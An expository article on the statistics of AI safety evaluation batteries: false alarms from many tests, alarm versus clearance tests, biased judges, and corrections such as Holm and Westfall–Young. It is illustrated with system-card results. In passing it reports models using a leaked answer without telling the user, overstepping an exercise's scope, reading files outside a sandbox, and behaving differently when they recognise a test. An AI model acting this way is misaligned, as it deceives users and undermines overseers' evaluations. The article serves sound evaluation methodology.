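# Multiple testing and composite indexes in large AI safety evaluation batteries

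## What a safety evaluation battery is and how its summary can mislead

A safety evaluation battery is a set of safety tests that an AI developer or an outside evaluator runs on the same model and summarises together. The tests cover behaviour that could do harm, such as helping to build a weapon, lying to a user or trying to get round a restriction. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, which are technical reports on how they built, tested and released a model. A card can run to more than 200 pages, so many readers will rely on its summary, which may be a verdict, a list of problems or a single score.

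Two areas of statistics apply to that summary. Work on multiple testing covers the errors that accumulate when someone runs many statistical tests and then picks out the positive results. Work on composite indexes covers single numbers that combine several scores, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. AI evaluators need both because a battery produces many results and people want one answer from it.

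### From one prompt to a summary

The smallest piece of a battery is an item, which is a single prompt, task or scenario. The evaluator gives it to the model, which may answer in one message or take a long series of actions with software tools. A judge then rates the response. The judge can be a person, but is often a second AI model because there are thousands of responses to read. The items on one kind of behaviour make up a test, and the evaluator combines their ratings into a test score, such as the share of harmful answers or the average rating on a ten-point scale. Someone then has to decide what the test scores mean when taken together.

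That last step can depend more on judgement than on a formula. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, checks each new model against thresholds for catastrophic risk under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel. Mowshowitz grants that the decisions mostly turn out well, but complains that for biological risks nobody outside the company can tell which higher number would have triggered the next threshold.

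### The statistics of a single test

Suppose a developer will accept harmful answers to at most 2% of prompts of some kind, and tests a model on 200 such prompts. The model gives nine harmful answers, or 4.5%. Its true rate over all prompts of that kind may be above 2%, or it may be 2% or less and the sample was unlucky.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the evaluator assumes until the data count strongly against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the true rate is no higher than 2%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. If the prompts are independent of each other, the chance of k or more harmful answers among n prompts is

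P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from k to n,

where p is the true rate. For nine or more out of 200 at a true rate of 2%, this comes to 0.02. That is not the probability that the model is acceptable, although people often read it that way. It is the share of samples in which a model exactly at the limit would look this bad or worse.

The significance level is the p-value at or below which the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis. It is conventionally 5%, and the evaluator should fix it before seeing the data. In the example, the evaluator flags the model if it gives eight or more harmful answers, because a model exactly at the limit gives that many in 4.9% of samples.

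Power is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. It depends on the model's true failure rate. If that rate is 6%, the 200-prompt test detects the problem 92% of the time. If it is 4%, still double what the developer accepts, power is only 55%.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range instead of a yes or no. Across repeated samples, 95% of the ranges calculated this way contain the true value. For nine harmful answers out of 200, Wilson's formula, a standard one, gives a range of roughly 2.4% to 8.3%. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes about four times as many items.

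Statistical significance doesn't measure how much a result matters. Two results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, illustrate this. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of bad behaviour, it graded them more leniently if the instructions named Claude as the author. Anthropic calls this bias clear, but it amounts to only 0.1 points out of ten. In another test, on coding tasks with a leaked solution in the files, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. That was more often than three other Claude models did, but the sample was too small for the differences to reach significance. The second result seems more worrying, yet a list of significant differences would leave it out.

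### Why more tests mean more false alarms

A false alarm is a test that the evaluator flags as a failure although the model's true behaviour is acceptable. If each of m independent tests has a probability α of a false alarm, the chance that none of them goes off is (1 − α)ᵐ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. At the 5% level this grows quickly:

| Number of tests | False alarms on average | Chance of at least one |
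|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 40 | 2 | 87% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% |

A model with nothing wrong with it will probably fail at least one test in a battery of 20. If one failure is enough to delay a release, the developer will delay most good models.

The right-hand column of the table assumes independent tests, but tests that share prompts or a judge tend to raise false alarms together. The average number of false alarms then stays the same, but more runs have none and a few have many. The table also assumes that the model's true rates are exactly at the limits. If the true rate were 1% instead of 2%, the 200-prompt test above would raise an alarm about once in a thousand runs, and 20 such tests would produce at least one alarm only about 2% of the time. This margin disappears when the evaluator compares a new model with an old one and takes "no difference"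 as the null hypothesis, because an unchanged model is then always exactly at the limit.

Real failures don't stand out from false alarms. If a model is exactly at the 2% limit on 19 of 20 such tests and at 4% on the other, there will be, on average, 0.94 false alarms and 0.55 true ones.

### What a current battery contains

The September 2026 card covers refusal of harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias, malicious use of coding agents and honesty, among other topics. For its broadest part, which Anthropic calls the automated behavioral audit, Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model probes the model under study in a simulated situation drawn from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, fake the results of software tools and rewind the conversation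 to try again. In some sessions, the model under study gets real tools on an isolated computer.

A separate judge model then scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, 60 of which Anthropic defines in the card. They include uplift for biological weapons, sycophancy, false claims of having finished a task, warmth, and "fun or funny behavior". The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a session about personal finances also gets a score for political propaganda. As a result, the absolute scores depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

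The headline number, "misaligned behavior", is a separate dimension that the judge scores directly, though a reader might take it for a weighted sum of the others. It is a catch-all for concerning conduct, including both cooperation with misuse and harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic averages the score over all the sessions. On this measure, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In July, Anthropic had summarized Opus 5's results on the same audit by calling it its "most aligned model to date".

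Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval, but Anthropic mentions no correction for the number of dimensions in its account of the audit. The account mainly compares Mythos 5.1 with three older models, which makes 180 comparisons across 60 dimensions. If nothing had changed between the models, tests at the 5% level would still find nine differences on average, about half of them in the bad direction. Counting only pairs whose intervals don't overlap is a much stricter rule. For two independent and equally precise scores, it corresponds to a significance level of about 0.6%, which reduces the expected number of false differences from nine to about one. The audit's large differences are therefore probably real, but the "slight" ones deserve more suspicion.

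The intervals also leave out some sources of error. Anthropic has two investigator models each run one session of every conversation scenario, and sessions on the same scenario tend to be similar. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, an interval that treated all the sessions as independent would be about 18% too narrow for generalizing to new scenarios. A mistake that the judge makes every time doesn't widen the interval. The judge in this audit was Claude Mythos 5, which was also one of the investigators.

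Anthropic does not always use averages. For one analysis of the models announced in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an investigator with access to the model's internal states reviewed the audit transcripts. A judge scored the transcripts from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reported the share that scored 6 or higher. Reporting this share instead of an average can reverse which of two sets of transcripts ranks higher. Ten transcripts that all score 3 have an average of 3 and a share of 0%, while nine that score 1 and one that scores 10 have an average of 1.9 and a share of 10%.

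The audit is growing. Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 scenarios for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and scored roughly 30 dimensions, according to the online summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Thirty independent tests at the 5% level give a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, and 60 tests give a 95% chance. Capability evaluations can involve even more measures. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses the abilities of AI models, based its review of Mythos 5.1 partly on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and reporting practices of system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

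### Missed failures

The opposite error is a missed failure, in which the model has an unacceptable behaviour that the summary does not show. One cause is low statistical power, as in the 200-prompt test that fails to detect a doubled failure rate 45% of the time. Anthropic's recent experience suggests several others.

The simplest way a summary can mislead is that no test in the battery covered the situation. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real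 people and organisations. The failure was common enough that a few dozen runs in the right setting revealed it. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught the recent cyber incidents and its internal evaluations did not. In a post about such incidents, it writes that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging".

Sometimes a failure is already in the records, but nobody has noticed it. One of Anthropic's partners found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. When the partner searched its older results, it found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same evaluation.

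Anthropic responded to these cases in part by adding metrics for sandbox escapes and motivated reasoning. This is sensible, since each new test closes a gap, but each one also makes the battery larger and adds another chance of a false alarm.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the results. If recognising the test makes the model more careful, every score in the audit is too good, and running more sessions won't correct the error.

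An average can hide a failure that the judge caught, because a few severe sessions barely change an average over thousands of harmless ones. Other behaviours are too rare to appear in the test sessions, and Anthropic considers some so rare that no feasible number of sessions could characterise them well.

Finally, the people who write the summary decide what goes into it. Before publishing the September card, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft with the company's internal discussions. The review called the draft accurate but noted that it omitted one borderline audit result, on a dimension for sensitive content. Anthropic replied that it had left the result out because it was within noise. With 60 dimensions, leaving out such results is reasonable, since reporting every small fluctuation would fill the card with false alarms. But "within noise" means only that the data could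 not distinguish a change from chance, so the result could still reflect a small real regression.

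## The verdict on one test, and rules that combine verdicts

Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses which claim to assume until the evidence goes against it. That choice affects how often the evaluator mistakes a real failure for noise.

### Proving danger and proving safety

Suppose a test has 500 items and the limit on the failure rate is 1%. The evaluator can assume that the model's true rate is within the limit and look for evidence that it is higher, as in the 200-prompt example above. Call this an alarm test. Or the evaluator can assume that the true rate is at or above the limit and look for evidence that it is lower. Call this a clearance test. The burden of proof is on the evaluator in an alarm test and on the developer in a clearance test. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats the certification of language models as a clearance test, because the aim is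 to rarely certify an unsafe model.

The same count of failures gives a different p-value under each null hypothesis:

| Failures in 500 items | Alarm test (null: rate at most 1%) | Clearance test (null: rate at least 1%) | Verdict at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 | cleared |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.040 | cleared |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.12 | neither |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | neither |
| 9 | 0.067 | 0.97 | neither |
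| 10 | 0.031 | 0.99 | alarm |

Two failures are a rate of 0.4%, well under the limit. That is no sign of danger, but it doesn't establish that the model's true failure rate is below the limit, because a model exactly at the limit would have two or fewer failures in 12% of samples. Any count from two to nine leaves open whether the true rate is above or below the limit.

So a missing alarm is not evidence of safety. A model that fails on 2% of items, twice the limit, passes the alarm test in 46% of samples because it has fewer than ten failures. It passes the clearance test in about one sample in 2,000.

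Alarm tests also get easier to pass as they get smaller. With 50 items, the same model would pass 92% of the time, so a developer facing an alarm test has a reason to keep it short. Clearance tests get harder to pass as they get smaller. A 50-item test can never clear a model for a 1% limit, because a model exactly at the limit would get through all 50 items without a failure 61% of the time.

The clearance test is so strict that it often fails good models. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes the 500-item test only 29% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.1%, or the developer would have to run more than 2,500 items at the current rate. Limits for rarer and more severe failures require far more items. An alarm test is probably good enough for a minor fault such as an irritating tone, but only a clearance test supports a developer's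 public claim that a model is safe in some respect.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

Many safety tests have no fixed limit, so the evaluator compares the new model with its predecessor and faces the same choice. "No significant difference" is the verdict of an alarm test, as was Anthropic's "within noise".

The clearance version is a noninferiority test, which is common in drug trials. The evaluator first fixes a margin Δ, the largest worsening that would be acceptable. If d is the new model's failure rate minus the old one's, the hypotheses are

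H₀: d ≥ Δ and H₁: d < Δ.

The null hypothesis is thus that the new model is unacceptably worse (*Beyond Point Estimates*, 2026). The evaluator rejects this hypothesis if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for d is below Δ.

The two approaches can lead to very different release rates. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) consider a model whose true score has dropped by 0.20, measured with a standard error of 0.10, when the margin is 0.05. A rule that releases the model unless the drop is significantly larger than the margin would pass it 56% of the time, while a noninferiority test would pass it 0.08% of the time.

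Running both models on the same items makes the comparison more precise, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, but a small test still leaves wide uncertainty. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares successor models with their predecessors in nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four. For two of the increases, 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and the paper sensibly bases its claim about regressions on those two. Small changes on a test of this size are weak evidence of safety. If two models disagree on 10 of the 40 scenarios, five in each direction, the measured difference is zero but the interval extends about 15 points either side, so a regression as big as GPT's would still be possible.

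The sample must also be large enough to test the margin. *ReSI* (2026), a method for improving a model's safety in repeated rounds, accepts a new version only if its rate of answering harmless requests has dropped by at most three percentage points. It sets a separate condition of the same kind for following instructions, and checks each condition on 50 examples. Each harmless request is therefore worth two points, so the first condition allows a net loss of one request. Suppose the original model answered every harmless request and the new version's true rate is 94%, which is double the permitted drop. The new version would still pass 19% of the time. A noninferiority test with this margin would need 99 requests without a single loss, so even a perfect score on 50 wouldn't be enough. The condition is reasonable as a quick screen during training, but it can't certify that the loss is under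 three points.

*ReSI* also rightly measures both of these drops against the original model, not the previous round. If each release may be one point worse than the last, the tenth may be ten points worse than the original, even though every release passed its test.

### Copies, repeats and bad judges

The p-values so far assume 500 independent items and a judge who makes no mistakes. If either assumption fails, the p-values are wrong even before correcting for the number of tests.

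Near-copies are common in safety datasets. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, 2025) criticize the highly repetitive structure of two popular prompt sets, AdvBench (harmful requests) and XSTest (mostly harmless requests that look harmful). Suppose the 500 items are five rewordings of each of 100 requests, and the model always treats the five alike. The evaluator then has only 100 independent observations. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit has a 37% chance of getting through them without a failure, compared with 0.7% for 500 independent items.

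Usually the rewordings agree only in part. If the items come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n items are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 items are worth about 167.

Repeated runs on the same prompt form a group in the same sense. Ten runs on each of 50 prompts give 500 results, but if results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, they carry only as much information as about 78 independent results. The extra runs measure more precisely how the model behaves on those 50 prompts, which is sometimes all the evaluator wants to know, but they add little information about other prompts. The simplest remedy is to average the results within each group and treat the averages as the observations. Less obvious groups need the same care. Zhang and colleagues mention items that share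 a source document, a writer or a batch of annotations.

Some choices about how to run a test also change its result, and no confidence interval covers them. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, against a small Llama model. They varied minor details such as the chat template and the numerical precision. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests with a system prompt, and on 47% without one. Two careful teams could therefore report success rates 14 percentage points apart for the same attack on the same model, without either making a sampling error.

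Judge errors can move a verdict in either direction. Write TPR for the share of true failures that the judge flags, and FPR for the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. A limit L on the true failure rate then corresponds to a limit

L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L

on the rate that the judge reports. Take a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, which sounds decent. A flawless model will appear to fail 2% of the time, and the 500-item alarm test for a 1% limit will go off in 54% of samples. A judge that never raises a false flag but misses half of the failures has the opposite effect. It reports 0.5% for a model exactly at the limit, and the clearance test passes that model 29% of the time instead of 4%.

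Feng and colleagues' remedy starts with a small random sample that people label by hand. From this the evaluator estimates TPR and FPR, converts the limit to L′, and then tightens it to allow for the uncertainty in all the estimates. At the 5% level, the model passes only if the judge's reported failure rate is below

L′ − 1.645 × √[ L′(1 − L′)/n_J + L² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − L)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ].

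Here n_J is the number of items that only the judge has labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the human sample. The method is sound but works poorly at low limits. With the 90%/2% judge, 10,000 judge labels and 200 human labels, the threshold for a 1% limit is about 1.2%. Since the judge flags about 2% of answers even from a flawless model, almost no model can pass. A flawless model would have an even chance of passing with about 800 human labels. The main comparison in Feng and colleagues' paper uses a limit of 25%, where a couple of false flags per hundred answers hardly matter. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small human sample with a large judged one, but it estimates the failure rate rather than testing it against a limit.

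When two models are compared, judge errors that affect both equally cancel out, but errors that depend on style do not. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) illustrates this with synthetic data on two versions of a feedback tool and a judge that favours long answers. The version with plainer, shorter answers was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower, even though the judge agreed closely with human ratings on the usual measure.

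High agreement is generally poor protection against false findings. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges scoring on a five-point scale, the risk of a false finding was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so the intervals are narrow and even a small bias looks significant. On pass/fail data, closer agreement lowered the risk, but false findings could still occur about 37% of the time at an agreement of 0.81 (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance).

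Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference as the correction. In its basic form, the evaluator takes the judge's average over all items and adds the average difference between human and judge labels (human minus judge) on a random subset that people have also labelled. In the feedback example, 15 human labels per version moved the estimate from −0.08 to +1.43, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The method still needs human labels, which are scarce. By Arawjo's formula, if the squared correlation between judge and humans is 0.4, 50 human labels plus 1,000 judge labels are worth about 81 human labels.

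### Intervals for small samples

Even with independent items and a perfect judge, the standard formulas can fail when the sample is small. Beyer and colleagues report that common jailbreaking datasets, which test whether tricks can get a model to answer harmful requests, hold only 100 to 500 prompts. Researchers often cut them to as few as 40. Even when the method for computing it works, a 95% interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3% with 75 successes in 150 attempts.

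Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a free software package that picks a statistical method to suit the data, and tests the candidate methods in simulations with 15 to 100 items. For pass rates it used twelve true values between 2% and 98%. The textbook formula, known as the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ),

where p̂ is the observed rate. The bootstrap is a popular alternative, in which the analyst draws thousands of new samples from the observed one and looks at how much the rate varies among them. Both contained the true value in fewer than the promised 95% of samples:

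| Method, pass/fail data | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
| Bootstrap (percentile) | 69% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 95% | 91% |

The failures occur mainly when the true rate is near 0% or 100%, where safety test results usually fall. If a model passes all 50 items, the Wald interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap interval does too, because resampling 50 passes gives only passes. Wilson's interval runs from 0% to about 7%, a reasonable range for 50 passes. Coverage of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Beyer and colleagues use, never fell below 95% in the simulations, but the interval was about 10% wider than Wilson's.

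The bootstrap did even worse for the difference between two models on the same pass/fail items. Its interval contained the true difference only 63% of the time at 15 items and 89% at 100. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before calculating. If two models agree on all 50 items, this gives an interval of about ±5 points instead of one with zero width. In the worst case, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true difference 92% of the time.

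These averages depend on the mix of cases, and Arawjo deliberately included extreme ones. On samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap for paired differences reached 83% at 15 items and was adequate by 80 items. These results are better than the advice against bootstrap intervals below 100 items suggests. But a safety test in which nearly every answer is acceptable looks closer to the extreme cases than to a typical benchmark, so the advice seems right for safety work.

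### Any alarm, or all clear

A battery still needs a rule for turning dozens of verdicts into one. Under an any-alarm rule, the overall null hypothesis is that every behaviour is acceptable, and the evaluator rejects it and raises concern about the model if even one test flags a problem. Statisticians call this a union-intersection test because the null hypothesis is an intersection of claims (this behaviour is acceptable, and so is that one) and the grounds for rejecting it are a union (this test flags a problem, or that one does). The idea comes from Roy (1953), in *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction*, and was named after Roy by the time of Olkin and Tomsky (1981), in *A New Class of Multivariate Tests Based on the Union-Intersection Principle*.

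Because false alarms add up across tests, an any-alarm rule needs a correction, usually a stricter significance level for each test.

An all-pass rule clears the model only if every test clears it. The overall null hypothesis is that at least one behaviour is unacceptable. This is a union of the individual null hypotheses, and rejecting it requires rejecting all of them, which is an intersection. The rule is therefore called an intersection-union test, and it needs no correction for multiple testing. The standard source is Berger's *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980, published in a journal in 1982). Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine requirements under an industry standard, including breaking strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Berger proposes testing each requirement at the 5% level and accepting the fabric only if it passes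 every test. The risk of accepting bad fabric is then at most 5%, however many requirements there are.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the model is unacceptable on at least one behaviour, and pick one such behaviour, i. Write Rⱼ for the event that test j clears the model. The battery can't clear the model unless test i does, so

P(R₁ and R₂ and … and Rₘ) ≤ P(Rᵢ) ≤ 5%.

The tests don't need to be independent, so they can share prompts or a judge, as long as each one is valid on its own. The risk comes closest to 5% when the model is exactly at the limit on one behaviour and far inside it on all the others. If the model is at the limit on two behaviours and the tests are independent, the risk drops to 0.25%.

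The theorem applies only to clearance tests. "The model passed all 40 tests" can mean that each of 40 clearance tests showed its failure rate to be below the limit, or that none of 40 alarm tests went off, which is an any-alarm rule. Zhang and colleagues simulated both readings, with 512 observations per test and a new model that was slightly beyond the tolerance on one test and better than the old model on the rest. With a single test, a rule of releasing the model unless a test found significant harm released it 92.7% of the time. With 32 tests that rose to 99.7%, because the rule's correction for multiple testing made each alarm harder to set off. An all-pass rule built from noninferiority tests, each at the full 5% level, released the model 2.6% of the time.

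The model in this simulation was only just unacceptable, because its score on the bad test dropped by 0.022 and the tolerance was 0.020. The 99.7% figure therefore makes the no-alarm rule look worse than it would be against serious harm. But by a rough calculation, the rule with 32 tests would still miss a drop of 0.05 about a third of the time.

The all-pass rule can reject acceptable models. If each of 40 independent tests has a power of 0.9, meaning a 90% chance of clearing such a model, the chance that all 40 clear it is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. For a 90% chance overall, each test needs a power of 0.9^(1/40), about 99.7%. To reach that power in the 500-item clearance test for a 1% limit, the model's true failure rate must be no more than about one in 6,700 on every behaviour. A model with a failure rate of half the limit would need about 5,700 items per test, or 228,000 for the battery, whereas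 about 2,500 items give it a 90% chance on a single test. These requirements are lower if test results tend to rise and fall together, because a model with a lucky sample on one test is then likely to be lucky on others.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They allowed no digit's accuracy to fall by more than three points. In a second round of training, every candidate failed this check, even though the candidates had higher average accuracy than the old network. With only 35 to 37 observations per digit, the cautious bound used in the check required a safety margin of about 41 points, so no realistic candidate could have passed.

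Combining the same results in a different way won't necessarily help. Berger uses Lehmann's 1952 theorem to show that, under certain conditions, no other rule with the same 5% guarantee clears acceptable products more often than the all-pass rule, among rules where a better result never turns a pass into a fail. The remaining options are to collect more data, loosen the limits or drop tests. Dropping tests costs the least, so a developer who has to satisfy an all-pass rule always has a reason to keep the battery small, and whoever imposes the rule should therefore also set the list of tests.

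The guarantee also covers only one claim, that every behaviour is within its limit. Suppose the model passes only 33 of the 40 tests, and the developer publishes those 33 behaviours as a list of things the model does safely. If the model is exactly at the limit on ten of the 40 behaviours, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of those ten is on the list is 40%. A list of separate safety claims therefore needs a correction for multiple testing, as a list of alarms does.

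## Limiting the chance of any false alarm

The oldest corrections limit the chance that a list of results contains even one mistake. Suppose an evaluator runs a family of m tests, meaning a set that shares one correction. The null hypothesis is true in m₀ of them, and the evaluator wrongly rejects it in V of those. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is

FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

In a family of alarm tests, V is the number of false alarms. In a family of clearance tests, it is the number of unacceptable behaviours that the evaluator clears by mistake, which is usually a worse error. A procedure has strong control at level α if the FWER stays at or below α no matter which null hypotheses are true. Weak control covers only the case where all of them are true, so it lets the evaluator conclude that at least one is false, but not which.

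### Bonferroni, Šidák, Holm and Hochberg

Suppose ten alarm tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.011, 0.019, 0.024, 0.041, 0.21, 0.48 and 0.73. Without a correction, the evaluator flags seven of them at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the limit for each p-value is 0.05/10 = 0.005. Only two of the ten meet it. The proof, which Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) give in *Dealing with multiple testing*, is short. Each true null hypothesis has at most an α/m chance of a false rejection, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Therefore

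FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

This argument holds however the tests are related, so they can use the same prompts or judge. The shares can also be unequal. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance for drug makers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives an example that weights four endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures) at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The Šidák correction sets each test's significance level at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), the exact formula for independent tests, which gives 0.00512 for ten tests when α is 5%. It is also valid for positively correlated tests, but can fail if the correlation is negative. At the same α, Šidák's level is never more than 2.6% higher than Bonferroni's, and here it flags the same two tests.

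Holm's procedure gains more power and requires fewer assumptions. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with α/m, α/(m − 1), α/(m − 2) and so on, and flags each test until a p-value exceeds its limit. Hochberg's procedure uses the same limits but starts from the largest p-value. When the evaluator reaches a p-value within its limit, they flag that test and every test with a smaller p-value.

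| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm and Hochberg limit | Procedures that flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | all |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | all |
| 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | Holm, Hochberg |
| 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | none |
| 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | none |
| 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | none |
| 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | none |
| 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | none |
| 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | none |
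| 0.73 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | none |

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below α, even though its limits rise. When the evaluator first reaches a true null hypothesis, all the rejections so far have been correct, so at least m₀ hypotheses remain and the limit is at most α/m₀. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true nulls to have a p-value at or below α/m₀, and by Bonferroni's argument the chance of that is at most α. Holm's procedure is valid under any dependence among the p-values and flags everything that Bonferroni flags, sometimes more, so there is no good reason to prefer Bonferroni for a plain list of verdicts.

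Hochberg's procedure is slightly more powerful than Holm's. If two tests have p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Holm flags neither because 0.03 is above 0.025, while Hochberg flags both because 0.04 is below 0.05. But the FDA warns that Hochberg's procedure controls the error rate only under certain conditions. It works for independent tests and usually for positively correlated ones, but fails for some negatively correlated ones. Negative correlation can easily arise in a safety battery. For example, if a judge sorts each answer into "harmful", "needless refusal" or "fine", a sample with more harmful answers tends to have fewer needless refusals.

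All these procedures cost power. In the 200-prompt alarm test described earlier, with a limit of 2%, Bonferroni has this effect:

| Tests in the family | Harmful answers needed for an alarm | Power if the true rate is 4% | Power if the true rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 55% | 92% |
| 10 | 11 | 18% | 66% |
| 40 | 12 | 11% | 54% |
| 100 | 13 | 6% | 42% |

### Using the correlation between tests

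Bonferroni and Holm are valid even under the worst possible dependence between tests. If false alarms tend to occur together, there are effectively fewer independent tests, so a method that estimates the correlation can use a looser threshold for each test.

Westfall and Young's method limits the chance of any false alarm by reshuffling the data. Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with an old one on the same scenarios, and a judge scores every transcript on 60 dimensions. If the models behave identically, it makes no difference which transcript carries which model's name. A computer therefore swaps the names at random within each scenario, for all 60 dimensions at once, recalculates the 60 p-values and records the smallest. After several thousand rounds, the recorded minimums show how small the smallest p-value tends to be by chance, and the evaluator flags any real p-value that falls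 within the lowest 5% of them. The cutoff would be 0.05 if the dimensions were perfectly correlated and about 0.00085, almost the same as Bonferroni's, if they were independent.

In Romano and Wolf's method, the evaluator usually draws bootstrap samples and records the largest test statistic instead of the smallest p-value. The method also works in steps, as Holm's does. After flagging some tests, the evaluator recalculates the limit for the rest.

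These methods replace assumptions about correlation with assumptions about the data. The FDA notes that they usually need large samples, and that the error rate can rise if the two groups' results have differently shaped distributions. For example, two models might have the same average score, but one model's scores might vary much more.

Arawjo tested how much these refinements help in practice, using simulations for the evalstats package. The simulations covered eleven strategies, including no correction, for comparing every pair among 3, 5, 10 or 20 models or prompts (up to 190 pairs) on the same items. Each combination of settings had 500 simulated datasets, with 15 to 1,000 items and pass/fail, continuous or five-point scores. Power here means the share of datasets in which the truly best model differs significantly from every other model, which is a demanding standard.

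| Correction | FWER, pass/fail | Power, pass/fail | FWER, continuous | Power, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 36.4% |
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Hochberg | 2.3% | 22.0% | 3.2% | 40.6% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |

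Friedman–Nemenyi, a rank-based method from older machine-learning research, is clearly the worst. The others are within about two percentage points of each other, so the choice among them matters much less than the number of tests in the family. Benjamini–Hochberg had more power (26.0% and 45.5%), but it controls a different error rate. The main results omit uncorrected testing, so readers can't use them to tell how much power is lost by correcting.

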